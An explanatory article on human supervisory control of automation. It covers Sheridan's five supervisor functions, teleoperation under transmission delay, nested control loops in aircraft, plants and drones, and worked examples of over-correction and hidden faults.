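# Human Supervisory Control: Sheridan's Five Functions and Nested Control Loops

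## From direct control to supervision

In supervisory control, a person intermittently instructs a computer and receives information from it, while the computer runs a machine or process. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do the operators of nuclear and chemical plants. The person is the supervisor, and the vehicle, plant, robot or task that the computer runs is the controlled process. People usually give such systems a single label, such as "Level 3" or "human in the loop". Thomas Sheridan, an engineer and applied psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who developed the idea from the 1960s onward with William Ferrell and other colleagues, came to describe the supervisor's work more fully, as five functions: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning.

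The term "supervisory control" also refers to industrial supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, the networks that collect readings from plant equipment and relay commands to it. It is also the name of a branch of discrete-event mathematics in which the "supervisor" is a formal device, not a person, that permits or forbids events.

### The control loop

A household thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. Someone turns the dial to 20 degrees, which is the set point, the value the automatic controller has to hold. A sensor measures the room temperature. The controller subtracts the measurement from the set point, and if the room is too cold, it switches on the boiler, which is the actuator, the part that acts on the world. The room warms, the sensor registers the change, and the difference shrinks until the controller switches the boiler off. The measurement sent back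 to the controller is feedback, and the cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting is the control loop.

A boiler on a timer has no feedback loop. It burns from six until eight whether or not the window is open. Engineers call this open-loop control, as opposed to closed-loop control, which uses feedback.

A person can do a thermostat's job by watching a thermometer and adjusting a valve by hand. The control loop is still closed, but it runs through the person's eye and hand and stops whenever they leave the room. With a thermostat, nobody has to watch the thermometer, but somebody still has to decide that 20 degrees is right, notice that the radiator has been cold since morning, and turn the dial down before forty guests arrive. These decisions come up rarely and require different information. The owner of a thermostat mostly needs to know whether it works, rather than the temperature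 that a person at the valve has to track.

### The trouble with delay

Sheridan's interest in this change came out of teleoperation, which extends a person's sensing and handling to a distant place. In the 1940s R. C. Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory developed mechanical arms for handling radioactive material inside a sealed "hot cell". The operator stood outside and moved one arm. Linkages made a second arm inside the cell copy the motion and passed any resistance back to the operator's hand. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkages. Closed-circuit television then let the operator sit any distance away, as Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a survey of research needs for space. All of this was direct control, designed to make the operator's hands feel and perform as if they were inside the cell.

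Direct control stops working over long distances because the signal takes time to travel. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell measured how long a simple handling task took with a delay in the link. They concluded that under certain circumstances they could predict this time from performance measures that did not depend on the delay. Ferrell (1965) extended the work to more complex tasks in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*. Without being told to, most of his operators made a movement, stopped, waited to see the result, and then moved again.

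The strategy is sensible because an operator who steers continuously by an old picture will correct an error that the previous correction has already removed, and so will overshoot. Delayed force feedback is worse than delayed vision. Sheridan notes that, in both theory and experiment, the loop becomes unstable if the system continuously feeds the force back to the same hand that holds the control.

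Move-and-wait preserves accuracy and pays for it in time. Each movement is open loop, since the operator sees nothing of it until it is over, and each costs one full delay. Simplifying somewhat,

$$T \approx T_0 + N d$$

where $T_0$ is the time the task takes without delay, $N$ is the number of separate movements that the operator has to wait on, and $d$ is the delay for a signal to go out and the result to return. For a manipulator on the Moon $d$ averages 2.6 seconds, so a job of twenty movements takes an extra 52 seconds, which is tedious but bearable. For Mars, Ferrell and Sheridan later gave a minimum of 188 seconds, and the same twenty movements then cost more than an hour of waiting. (Their figure looks like the one-way travel time at closest approach. The real wait would be about double.)

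### Short goals for the remote machine

Nobody can shorten $d$, so only $N$, the number of waits, can be reduced. In their 1967 IEEE Spectrum article, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed doing this by putting a computer at the far end and giving it short goals to reach by itself. The operator would set a sequence of subgoals, occasionally adjust the machine's parameters, and guide the arm directly if necessary. The remote computer would read its own sensors and make the simple, routine decisions.

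A command language that D. Barber wrote at MIT for a computer-run arm shows what such a goal could look like. Its basic action was a movement in a given direction that ended when the sensors reached a specified state. The command "Move left until you touch something" sets up a complete control loop at the remote site. The arm moves until its touch sensor detects contact, then stops, and no message has to cross space in the meantime.

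Ferrell and Sheridan drew three loops. The remote loop is the one just described. The supervisory loop runs through the person, who sets goals and looks at results. The third loop, which they called local, runs entirely at the operator's desk, where the operator tries out commands on a computer model of the remote machine and immediately gets a prediction of what it will do. Such predictions also help with direct control. In one version, a stick-figure arm drawn over the delayed television picture immediately shows where the real arm will be, which saves several rounds of moving and waiting. Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, counts these predictive displays among the main products of thirty years of research on the problem.

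The obvious alternative to supervisory control was a robot that did the whole job alone. Ferrell and Sheridan thought the two approaches had much in common, since both need some intelligence in the remote machine, but a robot working alone would have to handle nearly every contingency itself. They used a small puzzle to show how much a person can contribute with little effort. A pair of jaws has to move block A to a new position on a flat grid, but block B is in the way. The jaws can be open or closed, and the jaws and both blocks can each occupy any of 100 positions, so a computer searching for the best route by brute force faces $2 \times 100 \times 100 \times 100$, or two million, possible states. If a person says "first move B over there, then move A", each step involves only the jaws and one block, and the computer makes two searches of 20,000 states each, which is 98 per cent fewer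 states in total.

Simon McCandlish tested whether operators would use automatic help well in an experiment at MIT, published as *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967). His operators watched a screen and turned knobs to lift a simulated block out of one hole and put it in another. The simulation included gravity, motor lag and breakage. After many hours of practice, the operators could also call on automatic routines for parts of the task, such as centring the block over the hole. Their goal was to use as few motor commands and routine calls as possible.

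The total eventually fell, but not at first. According to Ferrell and Sheridan, the operators initially used the routines to make the job easier rather than to improve their score, and they got worse at the part that no routine covered. When a routine had bugs, they kept calling up the display to reassure themselves that the system was still working. Ferrell and Sheridan give no figures for this, and it was a single simulated task. Still, it is an early sign that giving a person an automatic helper changes how they work as well as how many commands they give.

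Ferrell and Sheridan expected direct control to be quickest when the delay was short, and the best share of decisions for the machine to grow as the delay grew. They drew this as a qualitative curve, without measurements, and may have been too cautious about supervision. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, found an advantage for their form of supervisory control both with a three-second delay and with no delay. Sheridan offers the plausible explanation that a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant operator when it is about to hit something or drop what it is holding.

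The idea of supervisory control started with delay, but it requires neither delay nor distance. By the time of *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (1976), Sheridan was applying the scheme to aircraft, power stations, chemical plants and factory robots, wherever a person divides attention among displays and occasionally sends new programs to a computer that is in continuous direct control.

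### What counts as supervision

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report for the US National Research Council. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions. The staff also gather detailed information about the results and summarize it for the manager. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager has to be involved. An automated system allows the same exchange of orders and summaries between a person and a physical process. The analogy doesn't extend much beyond this exchange. Most controllers, for example, cannot question a foolish order as an employee can.

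The report came out of a two-day workshop of nine specialists in 1983 and gives two definitions of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, the supervisor sets a computer's initial conditions, adjusts it intermittently and receives information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors and effectors in the task environment. Under the broad definition, the computer only has to transform what passes through it. It may condense many readings into one integrated display, or expand a brief command into detailed control actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback on them.

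The strict definition of supervisory control, unlike the broad one, requires the computer to be able to act on new information by itself. Suppose an operator tells a remote arm to move its hand ten centimetres forward, and the computer calculates the necessary angle for every joint and sends the commands. This meets only the broad definition. The computer is working open loop, so if there is a pipe eight centimetres away, the arm will hit it. An arm with a touch sensor and an instruction to move forward until contact meets the strict definition, because the computer uses the sensor's signal to stop the arm at the pipe.

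Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of system is in use, because in both cases he or she sees and acts only through the computer. The two look alike as long as everything goes to plan. They behave differently when something unexpected happens between commands, and by then the supervisor already needs to know which kind it is.

The same line appears in Sheridan's own history of the field, *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), an essay that stops in the mid-1980s. It describes people working first by hand, then through displays and controls, and then with computers that improve the displays and carry out commands open loop. Later, the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and actuators, at least for short periods. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places direct control and supervisory control at opposite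 ends of a spectrum. That is reasonable for remote robots, since real systems mix the two. The strict definition is still more useful for thinking about the human role, because under it the machine can change what it is doing while the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

Supervisory control can work with a very simple machine. The simplest case in the 1984 report is a lift attendant who sees a passenger about to step in as the doors are closing, and presses the "door open" button. The button stops the automatic closing and reverses it, using a "computer" made of a few electrical relays. The attendant communicates with the machine only by pressing a button, but is already choosing between automatic modes instead of holding the doors back by hand.

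### Two layers of computer

Larger systems split the computing into at least two layers. The upper layer is the human-interactive computer, which takes the supervisor's commands, summarises results and may offer advice. The task-interactive computers below it each control one part of the process through their own sensors and actuators. Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 design already used this arrangement, with one computer beside the operator and another beside the arm. They split the computing partly to save expensive capacity at the remote site, since the computer on Earth could translate between human-friendly displays and machine code.

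One upper computer can supervise many lower ones. A hotel, for example, might have a thermostat in each of forty rooms and a computer at the front desk. The manager enters a single instruction to keep empty rooms at 16 degrees and occupied ones at 20. The desk computer checks the bookings and sends each thermostat a set point, and each thermostat closes its own control loop around its room. Sheridan and Hennessy stress this branching of control at the lower levels, which they call a proven principle of organisation in physical and biological systems. They add that the branching can repeat, with more layers of computers supervising other computers.

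However, the supervisor can no longer be aware of everything that happens. From any one level, activity at the other levels appears only loosely connected and is partly hidden. This is efficient in normal operation, because the manager does not need forty temperature readings a minute. During a fault, it can make the state of the system very hard to work out. For example, the front desk may show an average of 20 degrees while the guest in room 14 is freezing.

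## The five functions of a human supervisor

A supervisor who sees only summaries still has to decide what the system should do, tell it, and notice when something has gone wrong. Sheridan divides this work into five functions, which usually follow one another in time: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan and Hennessy defined them in a 1984 report, and Sheridan defined them again in a 2012 handbook chapter. The two sets of definitions mostly agree, but they divide some of the work differently among the functions. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, quote the 2012 wording and apply it to software that recommends films and music. An unsigned summary of the chapter's 2021 edition, *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (2026), lists the same five functions.

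### Planning and teaching

Planning starts from a goal that has usually already been set, such as supplying a certain amount of power by six o'clock. The supervisor also has to know what the system can do. Sheridan and Hennessy, drawing on work by Jens Rasmussen and Morten Lind, describe goals as coming down from the level above and resources and limitations as coming up from the level below. The planner uses both to break the goal into subgoals, decide which parts the computer should control automatically, and decide when to shut the system down. Planning does not itself change the controlled process.

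Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. This is nearly true by definition, since a supervisor would have little to do before the work began if the system chose all its own subgoals.

In his survey of research needs for space, Sheridan doubts that there is a general way to choose what to do by hand and what to give to the computer, and thinks that people probably have to decide afresh in each new context. He suggests that trying out the commands on a simulator first could help, as in the local loop that he and Ferrell drew. Although the operator would be typing real commands, this would still be planning because none of them would reach the real machine.

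In teaching, the supervisor turns the plan into instructions that the computer can carry out. The 1984 report calls this "instructing", and elsewhere Sheridan calls it "programming". The instructions can contain much more than a list of movements. For a remote robot, Sheridan includes goals, constraints, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and direct orders.

Under the 1984 definition, teaching also includes telling the computer in advance to end an action when it is complete or has become abnormal. An arm given the command "Move left until you touch something" therefore stops because of what the supervisor taught it. If the supervisor instead sees the arm heading for a pipe and presses a stop button, that is intervening.

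### Monitoring and intervening

When monitoring, the supervisor compares the computer's reports with what the plan led him or her to expect. In Sheridan's account of telerobots, the computer reports accomplishments and difficulties, and provides raw sensor data when the supervisor asks for it. The right response is usually to do nothing. In the definition that Rakova and Chowdhury quote from Sheridan's 1992 book, operators program the computer "intermittently" but receive information from it "continually", so they monitor during the long gaps between commands.

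Sheridan and Hennessy also count adjusting a set point by hand as monitoring, provided automatic control continues. Although a new set point is a command, they classify the adjustment this way because the automation still closes the control loop. For example, someone who turns a thermostat from 20 degrees to 19 because the room feels stuffy is monitoring, since the thermostat still controls the boiler. Switching the boiler on and off by hand would be intervening, because the person would then be doing the thermostat's job.

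The rule works well for small corrections, but the 1984 report, which uses the phrase "minor adjustments", sets no limit on what counts as minor. Purpose matters too. If the owner turns the same dial by the same amount because forty guests are coming at eight, he is carrying out a plan, and the turn looks more like teaching. So to work out how much of a supervisor's day went on each function, an observer would need both a log of button presses and the reason for each one.

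The 2012 wording leaves adjustment out of monitoring, which it defines as making sure that everything is going as planned and detecting failures. A researcher using that version could reasonably count every set-point change as teaching, and would then record more teaching and a more passive kind of monitoring for the same behaviour.

In the 1984 definition, the supervisor may intervene in automatic operation to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency by hand, or to carry out maintenance or repairs. The 2012 definition adds a case in which the supervisor takes direct control after the system has satisfactorily reached its goal. Under the same definition, a supervisor facing an emergency interrupts the automatic control, specifies a new goal and reprograms the computer.

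An intervention therefore does not necessarily mean that the automation has failed. Suppose a car steers itself only on motorways. A driver who takes the wheel at the exit has intervened, and so has a driver who grabs it to avoid a lorry. Anyone who judges the car by its number of interventions has to count these two kinds separately. Otherwise, a car that makes many short, faultless trips will look worse than one that makes a few alarming trips.

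### Learning

For Sheridan and Hennessy, learning means taking from experience whatever is needed to plan or perform the other functions better. The input is the supervisor's memory or the computer's record of what happened, and the output is a change in the supervisor's mental model, which is his or her understanding of how the system behaves.

The person is the one who learns here. When a thermostat adapts to a household's habits, it changes its own behaviour, but the owner may learn nothing and may now understand the heating less well, because last winter's experience no longer applies.

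The computer can still help the supervisor learn. Sheridan and Hennessy propose that it keep an operating history, so that operators could ask what happened and when, and draw on other operators' experience as well as their own. Operators could also ask what would happen if they did something different, and the computer could use a model of the process to simulate the result faster than real time.

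### An airliner descent

A hypothetical flight shows how the five functions work together. An airliner cruising at 35,000 feet has to cross a point near its destination at 10,000 feet. A flight management computer calculates the route and speeds, and an autopilot moves the control surfaces.

The crew start by planning. They look at the arrival route and the forecast wind. By a common rule of thumb, an airliner needs about three nautical miles to lose 1,000 feet, so losing 25,000 feet takes about 75 miles. They allow ten more for slowing down, so the descent should begin about 85 miles before the crossing point. They also agree that the autopilot will fly the descent and the captain will land by hand.

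They teach the computer this plan by entering the arrival route, the height at the crossing point and the forecast wind. They check that the computer's own starting point for the descent is close to 85 miles, and then set a lower altitude on the autopilot's panel. The aircraft begins to descend at the starting point without further commands.

The tailwind turns out to be 30 knots stronger than the forecast the crew entered. Over a twelve-minute descent, the extra wind would carry the aircraft six miles farther and leave it about 2,000 feet too high at the crossing point. The crew are monitoring, so they notice when the error is only a few hundred feet. They raise the speed set point from 280 to 300 knots. With the engines idling, the autopilot can gain speed only by lowering the nose, so the descent steepens. Changing the set point still counts as monitoring in the 1984 sense, because the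 autopilot is flying throughout.

If the pilots had instead pulled the lever for the speed brakes, the panels on the wings that add drag, they would have been acting on the aircraft by hand, as in intervening, while the autopilot kept flying, as in monitoring. The definitions don't settle which of the two functions this would be.

As the aircraft descends through 18,000 feet, an air traffic controller tells the crew to level off at 15,000 and turn left because another aircraft is in the way. The crew cancel the programmed path and give the autopilot a new heading and altitude, so they have intervened without touching the control column. If the other aircraft had come close enough to set off a collision warning, they might have had to disconnect the autopilot and fly the escape manoeuvre themselves. Later, with the runway in sight, the captain disconnects the autopilot and lands, as the crew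 agreed an hour earlier. This is intervention after normal completion, because the autopilot has done everything they set it to do.

At the gate, the pilots compare the wind they entered with the wind the aircraft met, and find that their forecast was six hours old. Next time they will ask for a newer forecast before the descent, and start down earlier if the tailwind is growing. That improves their planning and teaching. If they also realise they were slow to spot the error because both were looking at the radio, they can improve their monitoring too.

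### The functions in different operating modes

The crew's work changed a good deal between cruising and landing, although the aircraft and its automation stayed the same. Sheridan and Hennessy deal with such changes by setting the five functions against four modes of operation:

- normal starting and stopping;
- normal operation, including automatic control and fine tuning;
- managing faults while the system is running;
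- non-operation, when the system is down for maintenance or repair, or because nobody needs its output.

Asterisks in their table mark the functions relevant in each mode. Monitoring is marked in all four modes, learning in three, and planning and teaching in two each. The definitions under the table help explain this pattern. Planning is mainly for starting and stopping, when the supervisor decides what to hand over to the computer and when to shut down. Teaching prepares the computer for normal operation or tells it when to stop. During normal operation, the supervisor mostly watches and adjusts set points. The supervisor intervenes during faults and repairs, and when changing from one task to another.

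Monitoring applies even when the system is not operating. A reactor that has shut down, for example, still produces heat, so somebody has to make sure that the cooling works.

An asterisk means that either a person or a computer may perform the function. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that systems differ markedly in this respect, and they give the example of a nuclear power plant. In an extreme emergency, electronic circuits trigger the main safety systems, which insert neutron-absorbing rods and inject coolant at high pressure. The operators then take the follow-up actions. They manage less threatening failures entirely themselves.

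The response is therefore most automatic for the most dangerous faults, while a person handles the milder ones. This makes sense because designers can define an extreme abnormality in advance, and the right first response is nearly always to shut the reactor down and cool it. A smaller fault may have many causes and several acceptable remedies, some of which keep the plant running. According to the 1984 report, people were then thought to be far better than any computer at finding the best course in non-routine situations, partly because nobody could write equations for the plant in such a state or quantify what counted as a good outcome. Computers have improved enormously since, and the comparison may have changed, but a faster computer does not remove the difficulty of defining a good outcome.

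The question of who is in charge of a plant is too coarse for a designer. Five functions and four modes make twenty combinations, and the answer can differ between any two that matter in a given system. For example, an operator with almost nothing to do in normal operation may be running nearly everything an hour later.

### Five functions or six

Sheridan's count varies. His *Automation*, a short statement about the state of the field, lists six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. The extra function is diagnosis, which in the five-part list falls somewhere between detecting a failure and acting on it.

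The longer list makes it easier to identify what went wrong when a supervisor handled a fault badly. A control-room operator may notice an alarm at once, misread its cause, and then skilfully carry out the wrong remedy. That error is hard to place among five functions, but with six it is a failure of diagnosis. A louder alarm or better manual controls would not have prevented it, because the operator lacked a way to tell the possible causes apart.

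Diagnosis and intervention can also occur without each other in successful cases. An operator who traces an alarm to a broken sensor may rightly leave the plant alone. The automatic safety systems in the nuclear example intervene without a diagnosis, acting when a few measurements pass their limits and leaving the operators to find out why. Sometimes the only sensible policy, for operators as well as automatic systems, is to act before the cause is known.

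The division is less useful when nothing is wrong, as when a captain takes over for a planned landing and has nothing to diagnose. The five-part list therefore summarises ordinary operation better, while the six-part list is better for studying faults. No experiment could show which number is correct, because the same behaviour fits both lists.

### What kind of claim this is

The five functions describe a supervisor's roles but do not predict what the supervisor will do. The move-and-wait formula in the previous section gives a completion time that someone can check with a stopwatch, but the definition of monitoring gives no way to predict whether the crew will notice that they are 300 feet too high, or how long they will take to notice.

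The 1983 workshop concluded that no single or simple model of supervisory control was appropriate at the time. In his statement on automation, Sheridan compares the problem to modelling "management", which is too general to expect one model to cover. He expects many models to apply to the separate functions, using what psychologists know about attention, memory, workload, decisions and so on. He also admits that the proper human role in each context is still difficult to understand, even with the functions laid out.

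A description of supervision can still fail by leaving out something important that supervisors do, or by fitting so many situations that it no longer distinguishes supervision from anything else. Rakova and Chowdhury raise a version of the second problem. They started with a diagram of a person using a recommender system, which suggests items, records the person's clicks and updates itself. They redrew it in two ways as supervisory control and found both adequate. In one drawing, the person supervises the software through a display of recommendations. In the other, the software supervises the person, with the clicks as its display and the recommendations as its controls.

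This is a fair warning about diagrams, which show a supervisor only as a box with arrows going in and out. The definitions of the five functions require more. A viewer who clicks on a film because it looks funny has changed what the software will recommend tomorrow, but probably hasn't planned that change or checked whether it happened. To count as a supervisor, the viewer would have to plan and monitor as well as click. The same test applies to the software. It may choose recommendations to keep the viewer watching and measure whether they work, but the people who run the service set that goal, and on the 1984 account one should look for a supervisor among them.

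## How the control loops nest

A supervisor usually repeats the five functions, some more often than others. A pilot checks the altitude dozens of times for every new instruction to the autopilot, and gives many instructions for every change in how the crew plan a descent. Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 report illustrates this repetition in a figure that shows the functions in a row, from planning to learning, with three feedback loops that have short, intermediate and long delays.

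### Three loops in the supervisor's work

The short loop stays within monitoring. The supervisor reads a value, perhaps adjusts a set point, and reads the value again. In the airliner descent, the crew saw an altitude error of a few hundred feet and entered a new speed set point. Each cycle takes seconds, or a minute or two if the aircraft responds slowly.

The intermediate loop runs from intervening back to teaching, and each pass takes minutes. When air traffic control told the crew to level off at 15,000 feet, the crew cancelled the programmed path and then had to tell the autopilot what to do instead. The information in this loop is the reason the old instructions no longer work, followed by a new goal. The crew then start monitoring again, against the new goal.

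The long loop runs from learning back to planning and carries changes in the supervisor's mental model. At the gate, the crew learned that their wind forecast had been six hours old, a finding that can improve only the next flight. The loop takes hours at the least, and in a power station that shuts down once a year, a lesson about restarting may go unused for a year. These times are only illustrations. The 1984 figure gives none, which is sensible because an aircraft and a chemical plant would need different ones.

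*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, reproduces a later version of Sheridan's figure and describes it as "functional and temporal nesting". The nesting is functional because the inner loop contains only monitoring, the middle loop runs from teaching to intervening, and the outer loop includes all five functions. It is temporal because the inner loop repeats many times during one turn of the outer loop. If the crew check their altitude every ten seconds during a twelve-minute descent, they go round the inner loop 72 times. They may go round the middle loop once, and they are still at the start of the outer loop, with nothing yet to compare.

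In this version, the operator can complete the inner loop without adjusting anything. Noticing something unusual, or finishing one part of the check, leads the operator to check further. For example, a pilot who sees less fuel than expected and then looks at the flow gauge has completed the loop without touching a control.

Hawley and colleagues also derive a training order from the figure. Trainees would start with monitoring and intervening, then move on to learning and teaching, and finally to planning, with periods of real work in between. They report no test of this order. It is plausible that someone who has never watched the process go wrong will plan badly. But an intervention usually ends with new instructions to the computer, so a trainee who can intervene but not yet teach would have to stop halfway round the middle loop.

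Sheridan and Hennessy assign events as well as functions to the loops. Normal running belongs to the short loop, minor faults and routine starts and stops to the intermediate loop, and major faults to the long loop. A major fault can require a new plan as well as an immediate response. In an engine fire, the crew should shut down the engine in a faster loop, but they then have to decide where to land with one engine fewer, using what they have just learned about the aircraft. The long loop is long only relative to the other two, and an emergency can shorten all three, so the crew may have to make this new plan in ten minutes.

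### Controllers inside controllers

Engineers also use "inner loop" for a different kind of nesting, in which they draw machines as loops within loops. In the simplest form, shown in Sheridan's (1984) *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, an upper loop runs through the supervisor and the human-interactive computer, and a lower loop runs through the task-interactive computer and the controlled process. The connection between the two computers typically delays data or limits how much can pass. Distance can cause this, and so can sharing. If one upper computer serves ten lower ones in turn, each lower one has to wait, even if they are all in the same room.

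Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe more levels of nested loops for uncrewed aircraft. The innermost loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable and pointing the right way. The next loop is navigation, which gets the aircraft to each waypoint on time and keeps it out of no-fly zones. The outermost loop is mission management, where someone decides what to observe with the sensors and how to respond to the findings. Each loop sets the goal for the one inside it. For example, "Photograph the bridge at noon" becomes a route, the route becomes a heading, and the heading becomes an angle of bank. A fourth loop, drawn with a dashed line, monitors the health of the aircraft's systems. The operator attends to it intermittently, when the other loops leave time.

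These controllers all run at once, and a computer can run any of them, whereas a person performs the supervisor's three loops at different moments. Flight control and the supervisor's short loop are both called the "inner loop", but the short loop doesn't belong inside flight control. The supervisor adjusts a set point from outside the automatic controller, so even the supervisor's quickest loop encloses the automatic loop it adjusts. The supervisor can apply all five functions to any layer of the machine, for example by monitoring navigation or taking over flight control by hand.

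Failures also spread differently in the two kinds of nesting. If flight control fails, navigation and the mission fail too, because the aircraft can no longer follow a route. A supervisor who neglects monitoring for ten minutes can still plan, though with worse information. Because the machine's outer loops depend on its inner ones, an operator who has to fly the aircraft by hand must put that first and has little attention left for the route or the cameras. Cummings and colleagues attribute numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military drone, to operators who were overloaded or attended to the wrong loop, though they give no count.

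With several aircraft, the operator works through a single mission manager and leaves the two inner loops of each aircraft to automation. To see how much this helps, Cummings and colleagues reviewed earlier simulator studies, estimated how automated each loop was, and noted the most vehicles one person had controlled effectively. Every study had automated flight control. In four of the conditions, the mission loop worked in roughly the same way, with the computer proposing an action and the operator approving it. Among these four, the maximum was two aircraft where the operator had to navigate unaided, four in the two conditions where the computer also proposed the navigation, and twelve where the computer navigated by itself.

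The increase from four to twelve probably overstates the benefit of automatic navigation. The twelve were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly one way at high speed and leave an operator little time to do anything except choose goals. Cummings and colleagues also assigned the degrees of automation afterwards, to studies designed for other purposes, and the original researchers had mostly relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. The numbers are poor guides to how many aircraft a given person could handle, but they support the general point that the operator's workload depends on which loops still need a person as well as on the number of machines.

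### Why an outer loop has to run more slowly

An outer controller acts by changing the goal of the controller inside it, and then judges the result. If it judges too soon, it sees an error that the inner controller is already removing. Suppose that a navigation computer orders a new heading and the autopilot closes the gap smoothly, so that the gap remaining after time $t$ is

$$r(t) = r_0 e^{-t/\tau}$$

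where $r_0$ is the gap at the start and $\tau$ is the time constant, a measure of how slowly the autopilot responds. With $\tau$ at five seconds, 37 per cent of the gap remains after five seconds and 5 per cent after fifteen. A navigation computer that looked again after five seconds would find a large error and correct it, although nothing was wrong. After fifteen seconds, nearly any error it found would be a real one. Engineers commonly run the outer loop some three to ten times more slowly than the inner one for this reason.

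A person can cause the same trouble even when the machine works perfectly. Suppose the liquid in a tank is 10 centimetres too high. The supervisor checks the gauge once a minute and each time orders a correction for the full error shown. The pipework is slow, so each correction takes effect two checks later.

| Look | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error when correcting at every look (cm) | 10 | 10 | 0 | -10 | -10 | 0 | 10 |
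| Error when correcting once and waiting (cm) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At look 0 the supervisor orders 10 centimetres out. At look 1 the gauge hasn't moved, so he orders another 10. The first order takes effect by look 2 and the level is exactly right, but the second is still on its way, and by look 3 the tank is 10 centimetres too low. He now makes the same mistake in the other direction. Each error is the previous error minus the correction ordered two looks earlier:

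$$e_k = e_{k-1} - e_{k-2}$$

With these starting values, the level keeps swinging between 10 centimetres too high and 10 too low, repeating every six looks. The second supervisor orders 10 centimetres out, waits until the effect shows, and has nothing more to do. This is the move-and-wait strategy that Ferrell's operators found for themselves.

Waiting is not the only cure. If the supervisor corrects a fraction $g$ of the visible error at each look, the rule becomes

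$$e_k = e_{k-1} - g\,e_{k-2}$$

With $g$ at one half, the errors run 10, 10, 5, 0, -2.5, -2.5, -1.25, 0, and the swings die away. With $g$ above 1, the swings grow. The supervisor could also keep track of the corrections he has ordered. At look 1 he would see an error of 10, subtract the correction of 10 already on its way, and leave the valve alone. A predictive display makes much the same calculation for an operator controlling a distant robot arm. An outer loop that reacts only to what is visible now therefore has to run slowly. It can run faster with a good model of the effects still to come, but then errors in the model cause errors in control.

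Sheridan and Hennessy list two opposite failures: acting too rarely or too weakly to keep up with the system's drift, and acting so often or so forcefully that the corrections themselves make the system unstable. The reasons they give are mostly human. Operators act too rarely because the system has always behaved well, because they can't cope and want to avoid responsibility, or because they forget. They act too often because they distrust the system, don't know what it would do if left alone, or like to be involved. Delay makes both errors more likely because it can hide how large a correction is needed.

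### How faults cross from one loop to another

A fault often shows up in a different loop from the one that caused it. Suppose one operator supervises four aircraft surveying a coast, and the plan allows only enough fuel for calm air. Over three windy days, the operator has to call aircraft home early nine times. All nine get back safely, so each intervention, taken alone, looks like a success. Someone has to look at the nine together to see that the plan carries too little reserve fuel. Faster or more skilful intervention wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the long loop and the operator is only correcting its effects in the intermediate one.

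The operator may not be able to correct the plan either. If company policy fixes the fuel reserve, whoever wrote the policy has to be told about the nine early returns, or the plan will stay the same even though the operator has learned from them. Hollnagel, a safety researcher, extends nested loops from individuals to organisations, where a body such as the US Federal Aviation Administration can maintain control just as a pilot does.

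Faults in the lower loops can be harder to notice, because a good controller compensates for them. Suppose a house needs 4 kilowatts to stay at 20 degrees when it is 4 degrees outside, and its boiler can supply 10. The thermostat runs the boiler 40 per cent of the time. Scale then builds up in the boiler and reduces its maximum output by 1 kilowatt a month. After two months the boiler runs half the time, after four months two-thirds of the time, and after six months continuously. If the weather stays the same, the room stays at 20 degrees throughout those six months. After seven months the boiler can supply only 3 kilowatts, and the room cools towards 16 degrees.

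A supervisor needs to see how hard the automatic controller is working, as well as how well it is holding its set point. If a boiler has to run longer and longer over six months to keep a house at the same temperature, an owner who watches only the thermometer gets no warning, and the eventual failure seems sudden. The boiler's running time would have shown the problem from the start. An autopilot can similarly hide a lopsided load by holding the controls further to one side until it reaches its limit.

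This problem is hard to design out. Sheridan and Hennessy conjecture that the more levels a command passes through, the more likely the supervisor is to lose control through a wrong action, unless the lower levels interpret the command to suit local conditions. But such adaptation can also hide faults, as when the thermostat compensated for the failing boiler so well that no one at the higher levels learned of the failure.

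Disturbances also travel in both directions between a driver's goals and the handling of the car. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, give the example of a driver who has to arrive earlier than planned and so starts to make riskier manoeuvres. In the other direction, a safety system that cuts in to steady the car changes how the driver manages speed and position, and a large enough disturbance also affects how they watch the traffic and the route.

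### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, who took part in the 1983 workshop, divided human behaviour in control tasks into three levels. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, as when a practised driver keeps a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as the checklist for a particular alarm. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from goals and an understanding of the system.

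The three levels correspond only loosely to the three loops, with skill in the short loop, rules in the intermediate one and knowledge in the long one. Cummings and colleagues make a similar match for the machine's stack, saying that flying by hand calls on skill while mission management calls on knowledge. This is a fair description of typical work, but there are exceptions. An operator who meets an unfamiliar fault has to reason about it in the middle of an intervention, and a planner who has scheduled the same delivery every Tuesday for a year may be following a rule. Practice also changes the level at which people perform a task. Hawley and colleagues note that an experienced operator may do without thinking what a beginner does by consciously following a rule.

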